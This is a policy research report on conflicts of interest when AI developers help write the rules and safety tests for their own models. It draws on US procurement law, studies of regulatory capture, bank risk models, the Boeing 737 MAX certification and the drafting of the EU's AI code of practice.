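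The FAR allows exceptions. A company may describe its own product at the government's request and still sell it. A contractor that helped with the work statement may still supply the system if it is the only possible source, if other contractors also helped, or if it took part in the development and design work. Agencies usually choose the most advanced firms for development, and these firms naturally design around what they already know and can often start production sooner. The FAR treats their advantage as unavoidable and therefore not unfair.

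Another exception lets industry representatives help an agency prepare, refine or coordinate a specification, as long as government officials supervise and control the work. In one FAR example, two toolmakers representing the American Tool Institute help refine the requirements for a purchase, and both may then sell the item. But a company that takes a contract to write the specifications and performance criteria for a computer purchase is barred from the first hardware purchase that follows. The two cases differ in who controls the drafting, so much depends on how closely officials actually supervise. The head of an agency, or a senior official with delegated authority, can also waive any of these rules in writing.

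### Two disputes and their outcomes

L-3 Services shows how the three conflicts work in practice. The Air Force wanted to combine the communications services it was buying for seven bases through 24 contracts. In January 2005 the Army hired Femme Comp to help with the planning, and one employee of SI International, Femme Comp's subcontractor, did the subcontractor's share of the work. The terms barred both firms from the later contract, and the Air Force's contracting officer, the official responsible for the purchase, agreed in April 2005 that SI could probably never compete.

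He changed his mind in June 2006. He reasoned that SI had worked only on the first phase, before anyone was due to write the work statement, and that there was a "clean break" between the phases. General Dynamics Information Technology then won the contract with another division of SI on its team. L-3, which had offered $244 million against General Dynamics' $271 million, protested.

GAO upheld the protest on biased ground rules. The contracting officer had not considered monthly reports showing that the planners had begun developing the work statement in June 2005, during the first phase. L-3 did not have to show that SI had written wording that helped it win. GAO asks whether the firm was in a position to affect the competition in its own favour, intentionally or not.

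The protest also succeeded on unequal access to information. SI's employee had joined site visits and had access to a Defense Department computer network. Nobody had recorded what he saw, because everyone had expected SI to stay out of the later competition. His confidentiality agreement bound him but not his employer. The two SI divisions submitted their plans for containing the conflict only after the work was over, and the Air Force took another year to approve the final version. GAO called such a plan "self-executing" because no official had seen, assessed or monitored it during the work.

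GAO rejected L-3's claim of impaired objectivity. Femme Comp's staff had advised the officials who evaluated the bids, including the bid with SI on its team, but GAO found no corporate tie between Femme Comp and SI and no direct financial benefit to Femme Comp from a good rating. GAO contrasted this with Ktech, a protest it had upheld in 2000. In that case, a firm was to help decide how strict some tests should be and monitor them, while also carrying them out as a subcontractor. Of the conflicts GAO discussed, the one in Ktech is most like that of a developer who helps set its own pass mark.

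The usual remedy for biased ground rules is to exclude the competitor that helped set them. One employee's planning work four years earlier had put a $271 million award in doubt, and GAO recommended that the Air Force exclude at least SI and investigate whether to exclude General Dynamics too. If General Dynamics stayed and replaced SI, the Air Force would have to let every bidder revise its offer.

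AAR Manufacturing, the sole supplier of the Air Force's old cargo pallet, had less success in 2020. The Air Force had paid a University of Dayton institute to develop an all-aluminium replacement, and the institute had hired Taber Extrusions, which shapes aluminium, as a subcontractor. Taber favoured a pallet made from four wide panels. Market research in 2018 showed several other manufacturers could not make panels that wide, and the Air Force switched to six narrower ones. When the Air Force invited bids for production, AAR argued that Taber had to be excluded. GAO rejected the protest, and AAR went to court.

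In *AAR Manufacturing, Inc. v. USA* (2020), Judge Richard Hertling of the Court of Federal Claims wrote that nothing can mitigate a biased-ground-rules conflict under the FAR, so Taber had to stay out unless an exception applied. The Air Force relied on the exception for work statements written by more than one contractor. The judge rejected it because, although several firms had contributed to the pallet's technical documents, only Taber worked on shaping the aluminium, so only Taber could review or influence that part. He also refused to count the manufacturers who had objected to the wide panels as co-authors, since otherwise anyone who asked a useful question at an industry meeting could face a conflict review.

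Taber fell within the exception for development and design work. It had advised on materials, tolerances and whether the design in the drawings was practical to make, and the judge accepted the contracting officer's view that this was development work. AAR argued that a better version of an old pallet was not a new product. The judge disagreed, comparing the pallet to the iPhone 4S, which took development work even though Apple already had the iPhone 4.

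AAR's other claims failed for lack of "hard facts". The only non-public information Taber had was test data on the abandoned four-panel design, which was irrelevant to the new one. AAR's suggestion that Taber might check its own work badly was speculation about a contract that nobody had yet won. The contracting officer had also made his decision easier to defend by collecting 14 statements from people involved and documenting his reasons.

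The contracting officer had accepted that Taber tried to steer the design towards its own machines, but the ban on biased ground rules did not stop Taber from bidding. The Air Force avoided a design that suited one company because it consulted other manufacturers, which had a reason to object.

GAO and the courts also disagree about how much proof a protester needs. In *B.L. Harbert-Brasfield & Gorrie, JV* (2010), the design consultant for an Army hospital had been in talks to buy a firm on the winning bidder's team. GAO upheld the protest because the consultant had been in a position to help that team, and it presumed that harm followed. It also doubted that supervision by officials could have stopped the consultant from using its special knowledge. GAO added that officials must investigate and contain the conflict even where a FAR exception applies. But the winning bidder, Turner Construction,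 sued, and the courts rejected GAO's decision, with the final ruling in 2011. A protester therefore has a stronger case with monthly reports like those in L-3 than with an argument about what an adviser could have done.

### Which remedy fits which conflict

In January 2025 the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed new conflict-of-interest rules in the Federal Register (*Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2025). The proposed rules set out more clearly than the current text what a buyer should do about each conflict.

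| Conflict | Remedies short of exclusion | Value of a firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | Share the information with all bidders early enough for them to use it | High, if it is in place from the start and officials can check it |
| Biased ground rules | Prevent the conflict: take advice from several firms, or avoid asking contractors for subjective judgement | Low, because the adviser has already affected the terms |
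| Impaired objectivity | Give the conflicted task to another firm, add internal controls, or accept a small and manageable risk | Partial, because staff still know who employs them |

A firewall limits the flow of information inside a company through measures such as separate offices, restricted computer access and confidentiality agreements. It can work against unequal access because the harm happens only if information travels from the advisory team to the bidding team. It doesn't prevent biased ground rules, because that harm is in the specification every bidder receives. The people who write the requirements already know what their company sells, and the bidding team can benefit from requirements that suit its product without speaking to them.

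Under the agencies' proposal, a sister company of the adviser could sometimes bid if both companies had strong firewalls in place. The agencies considered that this took a lot of resources and was suitable only where it benefits the government, such as in a field with few competitors. In other cases they preferred a clause in the first contract that bars the adviser and its sister companies from the second for a fixed time. This also lets the adviser decide at the outset which of the two contracts it wants. A buyer could accept some risk from impaired objectivity if the expected benefit were greater, but accepting an unfair competitive advantage would require a written waiver from the head of the agency or a senior delegate.

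The agencies also protected ordinary expertise. A company that knows more because it has done similar work has a "natural advantage", which is not a conflict in itself. Information from its own market research doesn't count as unequal access either, because the government didn't provide it.

Agencies proposed similar rules in April 2011 and withdrew them in March 2021. Congress ordered another attempt in December 2022, which led to the 2025 proposal. Comments on it closed on 17 March 2025, but it had not taken effect by 13 March 2026, when the FAR still had the old subpart.

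The Trump administration is rewriting the whole FAR. In the first phase, officials issued interim replacements for every part (Hogan Lovells, *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules*). The second phase, which will make the changes permanent, began on 23 June 2026 and continues through the year, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* (2026). The council that writes the FAR plans 12 proposed rules, and the first four cover 20 parts (Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*). The list in Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* does not include Part 9, which contains the conflict rules. Until the council finishes that part, agencies may be using interim wording that differs from the codified text.

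### How far the law reaches AI

The FAR's conflict rules can apply directly when an agency buys AI, because they are not limited to any particular kind of purchase. If an agency paid a frontier developer to write the performance criteria for a chatbot the agency planned to buy through open competition, the developer would normally have to stay out of that competition, like the company that specified the computers. If the agency had instead paid it to design and build a prototype, the development exception that protected Taber might let it compete. Several developers who refined the requirements together, under real government control, could argue that they resembled the toolmakers.

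The 2025 proposal would leave a gap in the conflict rules because it exempts contracts for commercial products. For commercial services, it exempts only subcontracts. The rules might therefore not apply when an agency buys a licence for a developer's ordinary software, but might apply when it buys the same model as an online service.

Most of the help developers give with AI rules happens outside procurement. A US biased-ground-rules conflict starts with work under a government contract, and a company can comment on a draft or sit on a standards committee without one. European law covers unpaid advice, as Fabricom established, but only when the adviser or a related company then bids for a public contract. Neither system stops a developer from helping to write a safety test that its own model will take.

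In a similar case described in the FAR, a contractor that helps a regulator build a system for processing licence applications should not consult for the applicants during that work or for a reasonable time afterwards. The 2025 proposal goes further and includes, in its list of likely impaired-objectivity conflicts, a contractor that helps an agency develop policies or regulatory procedures that may later govern the contractor itself. The three agencies warned that a contractor with large interests in the industry concerned might pose an unacceptable risk, whatever safeguards it offered. A developer that advises on its own rules is in this position, but the proposal would apply only if the agency had hired it as a contractor.

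Some of procurement law would work badly if lawmakers copied it for safety tests. A competition for a contract usually has one winner, so the losers have a strong reason to look for bias. L-3 and AAR brought their cases for this reason, and rival manufacturers told the Air Force about the wide panels. Every developer can pass a safety test, however, so even companies that compete for customers may all prefer a low pass mark. Advice from several of them is therefore a weaker safeguard than it was for the pallets, though rivals would still object to a test that only one of them could pass.

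The people whom a weak safety test puts at risk have no role in this system. To challenge a purchase before the award in the Court of Federal Claims, as AAR did, a company must be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest. Members of the public don't meet either condition, although taxpayers also lose when an agency buys a worse product at a higher price. An agency that buys a bad pallet uses it and will notice when it breaks. A government that sets a weak test for AI models may learn of the mistake only after a model that passed has harmed someone else.

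Procurement law's remedies would also have to change for AI testing. Sharing the adviser's information with every bidder makes a competition fairer, but sharing a test's questions with every developer could make the test useless. A buyer can turn away one bidder and choose another, but a regulator that excluded a developer from a safety test would have to leave its model untested or keep it off the market. If exclusion has a place in AI testing, it would have to mean keeping developers from writing the test.

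## What happened in other industries, and what has been measured in AI policy?

A government that kept developers out of the drafting would lose much of its expertise, so it matters how often a company's help skews a rule in its favor. Economists and political scientists have studied this in other industries for more than fifty years. They have good evidence that companies contact regulators far more often than anyone else, but less evidence that rules change as a result.

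### From Stigler's claim to a stricter test

The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Stigler expected every industry with enough political influence to use the government's coercive power to keep out newcomers. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. In his account, voters put up with such arrangements because following every issue would take too much time and effort, so they leave the details to representatives.

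Stigler's main example concerned a technical limit, much like a pass mark. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and states were setting maximum truck weights. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. To see whether economic interests explained the limits elsewhere, Stigler fitted an equation to the figures for each state:

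weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of a railway haul) + d × (share of highways with a good surface)

Stigler expected all three effects to be positive because farmers wanted heavy trucks, railways worried less about trucks where most freight travelled a long way, and good roads could bear the weight. The equation explained about half of the variation among 48 states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the effect of road quality was not statistically significant, although he described all three as significant. The pattern fits his theory but doesn't show that railways caused the limits in most states. He had direct evidence of their involvement only in some, including Texas and Louisiana.

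Scholars have treated Stigler's article as a founding text on regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, because of the words "as a rule".

Later economists worked out how capture might happen. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviewed models in which a legislature oversees an agency, the agency oversees a company, and the company knows more than either. He also covered jobs for former officials, lobbying by supplying information, and threats. But he called the empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter quote that passage with approval in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*.

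The same two scholars proposed a stricter test. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected to Stigler's advice that researchers should work out a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They define capture as the industry's own intent and action repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should:

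1. say what the public interest is, precisely enough that someone could prove the statement wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Some famous cases fail this test. In 1927 the US radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later scholars blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out rivals. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

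Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent is stricter than procurement law. The European Court of Justice and GAO were both prepared to act against an adviser who had accidentally biased the terms, whereas Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture. They accept that their standard may miss some cases, though they think false accusations are far more common. Their standard suits a historian deciding what went wrong, but an official choosing members of a drafting committee also has to worry about an engineer who sincerely recommends a test that his own company's model happens to pass.

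Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and is worth having if B − K is at least some minimum, η. Capture reduces its value by C. Capture is weak if B − K − C is still at least η, and strong if it is below. For example, take a rule with benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a minimum of zero. If capture reduces its value by 25, the rule is still worth 15, so it makes sense to repair it. If capture reduces its value by 50, the public would be better off without the rule, or with a new one.

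Stigler's followers often treated evidence of capture as a reason to deregulate. *Law Proofing the Future* applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that legislators should rely mostly on existing general laws, because large technology firms will shape any law written for their technology. Moss and Carpenter argue, by contrast, that weak capture is probably widespread and strong capture rare, so abolishing a flawed rule will usually make things worse. Nobody has estimated B or C for a test of frontier models.

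### Businesses that comment on US rules

The best statistical evidence of rules changing comes from the public comment process. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) used almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 to compare what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

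Comparing the two versions of a rule gives much better evidence than counting meetings, but the cause is still uncertain. Businesses may comment most on rules that an agency is already willing to change, or they may make better points. Earlier studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence.

Companies can also lobby while the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews an agency's finished draft. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules reviewed this way and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. A change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

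Much of the contact between lobbyists and agencies takes place before there is a proposal to comment on. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied off-the-record conversations at this stage, when lobbyists may try to shape a proposal or keep it off the agenda, and found that they sometimes succeed in shaping it. *Rulemaking in the Shade* covers the Environmental Protection Agency's standards for hazardous air pollutants from 1994 to 2009. Before the agency published its proposals, industry groups had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Senator Elizabeth Warren used this figure to argue that industry tilts the process from the start. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, disputed her conclusion in *Sen. Warren's Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. The figure shows that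 officials heard from industry far more often, but it doesn't measure how those contacts affected their decisions.

Tran and colleagues describe a more recent analysis by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love explains as a way of building a record that will stand up in court. By contrast, *Administrative Conference & Empirical Research* (2015), a law review article, credits studies sponsored by a federal advisory body with finding a high degree of bias towards regulated firms in the comment process. Together, these findings suggest that business comments can change rules, but that agencies often respond to a company's comment without changing the binding text.

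The comparison with AI is imperfect for two reasons. A developer that drafts a protocol with officials should have more influence than a company that only submits a comment. But these studies concern binding rules, which an agency must justify in public. Most US guidance on testing AI models is voluntary, and the government can change it, or a company can ignore it, with much less explanation.

### Banks that measured their own risk

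Banking offers a closer parallel to a company that runs its own test. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners bear losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the older method, regulators set the amount for each broad type of loan. The international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed a bank to use its own statistical models instead, with its supervisor's approval. The bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default and put the estimate into the regulators' formula. A lower estimate reduced the capital required, so the bank could lend more.

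*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, uses records of individual loans in Germany to study what happened. German banks moved to the new method in stages, so the economists could compare loans under both methods. In a 2016 version of the paper, they reported that the banks' estimates fell short of actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If 2 percent of a group of borrowers default, a one-point shortfall means the bank reported half the real risk.

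Loans made under the new method defaulted more often than other loans, but banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave to supervisors. Large banks gained most, as their capital requirements fell and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the old method.

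This study shows what happened under a rule, not how anyone changed one. Regulators wrote the formula, and banks skewed the result through the number they were trusted to supply. Supervisors had approved the banks' models beforehand, so approving a company's method is a weak safeguard if the company then applies it unchecked. The same problem could arise under laws like SB 53, which leave AI developers to assess their own models against thresholds they chose.

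Some borrowers default every year, however, so researchers could eventually compare the banks' estimates with what happened. No such record exists for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, so a developer's underestimate could go unnoticed until the harm was done. AI is easier to check in another way, because an office like CAISI can run its own test on the same model. Banks also gained from every reduction in their estimates, whereas a developer facing a single pass mark gains from a favourable measurement only if its model is near the mark.

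### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. US law allows the agency to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their wages. Under the proposed US procurement rules, this would count as impaired objectivity.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

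The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and different FAA staff had each received only part of the information about it. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

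Boeing also influenced one of the requirements it had to meet. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots, so Boeing wanted the FAA to approve a short course instead. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about how the MCAS software worked. That group was responsible for training requirements, and it set a weaker one than it might have if it had known the truth. Investigators could read internal messages and question witnesses, so this evidence, unlike the studies of comments, shows in detail how a company's conduct affected an official decision.

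The inquiries show that an agency can delegate so much that it stops noticing when the product changes. But they cover only one case, which investigators examined because it had ended in disaster, and the FAA has delegated checks on many aircraft that fly safely. The inquiries therefore cannot show how often delegation fails, or how many mistakes the FAA would have made with only its own staff.

That risk is greater with AI. The FAA had decades of experience with airliners and detailed rules to apply, and investigators could recover flight recorders from the wreckage. An AI office with about 125 staff has fewer such resources, and a developer can update its model many times a year. AI companies may also be tempted to describe a model's abilities selectively, as Boeing's pilots did with MCAS. So far, though, governments have mostly asked developers for advice and access, and have seldom asked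 developers' employees to certify models on an agency's behalf.

### Three studies of influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of capture in AI policy. It is based on 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

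Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Procedural obstruction was mentioned by only one interviewee, who suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing down the bodies that write AI standards.

Some of the agenda-setting concerned tests and standards. Companies published their own safety practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and interviewees worried that these became the starting point for regulation. One interviewee thought companies were also choosing the measures others used to judge harm. A former congressional staffer said that companies preferred to argue over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage because companies have better figures and can easily produce more.

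Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. The majority feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. Wei and colleagues recruited this small group partly through personal referrals, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviewees gave informed opinions about private dealings that leave few records, but these opinions cannot show that any particular rule changed.

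Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. Experts on the team had collected 25 of the articles. The researchers sampled the other 75 from 181 relevant Reuters stories, which they had narrowed down from 24,629 search results. The Reuters stories came from three periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the first period also covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

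The study found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, but none in 11 of the Reuters stories. Disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws were among the most common mechanisms. The most frequent justification for the companies' conduct, found in 16 percent of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

The results depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the experts had collected but in 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The researchers had chosen the first group because it dealt with capture, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage, though they still depend on what one news agency considered worth reporting.

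The labels were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they listed exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For another 35, they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. The procedure is reasonable, but another team might well reach a different total.

Several of the 27 mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do, need not involve a regulator. The list includes direct involvement in rulemaking but defines it as involvement without legal authority, so a developer that officials formally invited to help write a test might not count. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture and that their results cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They have counted reported tactics but have not yet shown the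 shift in policy that Carpenter and Moss's standard requires. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a conclusion that rests more on their wider reading than on the count.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran and colleagues, November 2026) has the largest set of documents, including 2,664 substantive comments on federal AI consultations. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates from mass campaigns and comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals. They then used a language model to extract the citations.

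Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, as a study of the food industry had found, but they saw no reliable difference. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters produced 55 percent of the self-citations. These 38 were organisations of several kinds, and only ten were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities.

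Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups, but industry as a whole supplied more than this suggests. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did. A company can leave the legal argument to its association and write only a short letter itself.

None of this shows whether any agency took the advice. Many of the consultations have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare with the comments. They also did not examine what each citation was for. Their evidence counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research through public comments, but it does not cover private meetings.

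All three AI studies record opinions, reported behavior or written submissions, and none compares a draft rule with the final text to see whose requests were adopted. Researchers can try this where successive drafts are public, as with the EU's code of practice.

### When companies' advice makes a rule better

An agency that changes a rule after hearing from a company may have learned something from it. Wei and colleagues say that industry participation is inevitable and often desirable, particularly in AI, where companies have technical knowledge that regulators need. They count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By that definition, it is not capture when a developer persuades officials to drop a badly designed test, even one its own model would have failed, because the change benefits the public.

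The political scientist Nolan McCarty makes a related argument, which Moss and Carpenter summarise. When a subject is complex, a regulator working for the public may have to rely on the industry's information, and its decisions will then seem to favour the industry. The public may still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated. An outside observer who sees only a favourable decision can't tell whether the regulator has been captured.

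Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, who said that comments containing data and technical recommendations were useful. Businesses often hold such data, so this offers an innocent explanation for part of what Yackee and Yackee found. It explains less of Haeder and Yackee's result, unless public interest groups rarely had anything useful to add when they lobbied alone.

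Whether advice improved a rule depends on what the rule is for. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees to name the goals of AI regulation and received 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the answers also included innovation, fairness and competitiveness. A developer that argues for a looser test in the name of innovation might serve the public by one interviewee's standard and harm it by another's.

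The same person can also give both good and self-interested advice. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress what the staffer considered helpful information, based on real expertise, "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals".

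## How much say did developers have over Europe's AI code and standards?

The European Union published successive drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, so outsiders can compare the changes with what companies asked for. Some provisions changed in the companies' favour, and at least one stayed in despite their objections. Europe's technical standards for AI are harder to study, because the committee that writes them doesn't publish its minutes or say who employs its members.

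### What the AI Act leaves open

Article 56 of the AI Act provides for the code. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk, which in practice means frontier developers.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk system. Under Article 40, if the software follows a harmonised standard, and the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the software meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The company could comply another way, but it would then have to show that its method was good enough. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance, which makes the wording of the standard even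 more important.

The Commission's request for AI standards covers only high-risk systems. The code therefore affects a developer such as OpenAI first, and the standards matter to it mainly when it or a customer builds a high-risk product on its model. The procedures differ too. According to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, a 2012 EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, but no EU legislation regulates how to draft a code. This left much to the Commission's discretion.

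### Who wrote the code

In September 2024 the Commission chose 13 independent experts, rather than companies, to draft the code and lead four working groups. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Euronews (2025) reported that about 1,000 participants could give feedback through plenary sessions and workshops.

Developers had better access to the chairs of the code's working groups. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, the chairs held separate workshops for companies that develop models. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the invitation list. The list also included European firms such as Mistral AI.

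About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, academics and smaller businesses, could attend only the working groups and plenaries. They had to submit questions in advance through an app, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They couldn't unmute themselves or type comments during meetings. Sources told the investigators that the organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the developers' workshops but never did. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and were told there that only minor changes were still possible.

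In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. It was right about the headcount, but developers could argue with the people writing the text in small workshops, while a children's charity in a plenary needed its question to reach the top ten.

The AI Act partly supports this arrangement. It lets the AI Office invite developers and national authorities to help draw up a code, and gives everyone else a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the result could be seen as a compromise, because the Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society. The chairs also had good reason to hear from the companies whose systems they were writing about. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another chair, defended the first draft partly by saying it would make developers mitigate risks "they are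 uniquely placed to address".

The Commission also hired three outside organisations to help run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Sources said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, thought such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could compromise the contractors. US procurement officials would probably worry about impaired objectivity if a contractor summarised comments from its own clients, though nobody has shown that any summary was slanted.

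The process became less open towards the end. Experts in the working groups complained of a lack of transparency that began around the third draft, in March 2025. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had met leading US companies separately and given them exclusive access to the latest text. If so, this was the most serious inequality in the process, since until then everyone could at least read the same draft. Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director and may have been well informed, but the article doesn't explain how he and Oueslati knew.

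Much of the evidence about access comes from anonymous insiders and from campaigners who want companies to have less influence. The Commission had not answered the campaigners' questions when they published. But Torchio and Goodger, who thought the Commission had mostly managed the drafting skilfully, also found the developers' privileged access concerning.

### Three provisions in four drafts

Developers must test for the systemic risks listed in the code. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a digital rights group, objected that the list favoured theoretical safety risks over documented harms to people's rights. It warned that companies would prioritise the risks on the list.

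The second draft split the risks into two tiers. Developers had to assess "systemic risks", such as nuclear threats and the loss of human oversight, but "additional risks for consideration" were optional. Google and Microsoft sent papers to EU governments asking for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional tier, and they used identical wording. The third draft made that change. A developer now had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, and the developer would be the one to judge. (Torchio and Goodger describe discrimination as optional from the second draft, but Google and Microsoft would hardly have asked to move a risk that had already moved.)

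The written request and the matching change in the next draft are unusually good evidence of influence for AI policy, since most studies of lobbying have only one of the two. They don't prove that the request caused the change, because the drafters had other possible reasons. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) suggests that the drafters read the Act narrowly. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, a risk must result from such capabilities, which would exclude discrimination because much weaker models can also discriminate.

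Civil society participants had heard a second explanation, that harm to people's rights arises more clearly in a finished product than in the underlying model, so the company selling the product should deal with it. They rejected this in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), arguing that the Act requires model developers to assess every systemic risk throughout a model's life, whatever duties other companies have.

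Either explanation might have persuaded the chairs without any lobbying. But the companies were also arguing that the code went beyond the scope of the Act, so the drafters may have got part of their legal reasoning from the companies. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft worked from a shared text, perhaps a trade association's, but it isn't evidence of what the chairs were reading.

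The final code, published on 10 July 2025, dropped the two tiers. Beyond the risks it names, a signatory must analyse whether others, such as major accidents, child sexual abuse material or harm to mental health, are systemic. Torchio and Goodger welcomed this but wanted the AI Office to add discrimination to the code's list. The companies kept part of what they had won in March. Birhane and colleagues say the code was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. That describes the third draft better than the final one.

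Outside assessment fared better in the final code. One participant from a non-profit told the campaigners that companies had pushed back against external evaluation, but the code still requires a developer to bring in outside evaluators for a new model that poses systemic risk, and to give them free access to the most capable version. A model is exempt if it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. A developer could try to interpret that phrase too broadly, but Torchio and Goodger expect outside assessment to become normal anyway, because companies want each new model to differ from the last.

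Changes to the reporting rules mostly favoured the companies. The final code kept deadlines for telling the AI Office about serious incidents, and developers must publish summaries of their risk findings. But developers don't have to give the AI Office their full report on a model until they release it, so officials may learn of a dangerous ability too late to act. The final code also left out earlier drafts' whistleblower protections, which would have given the AI Office another way to hear about a problem before release.

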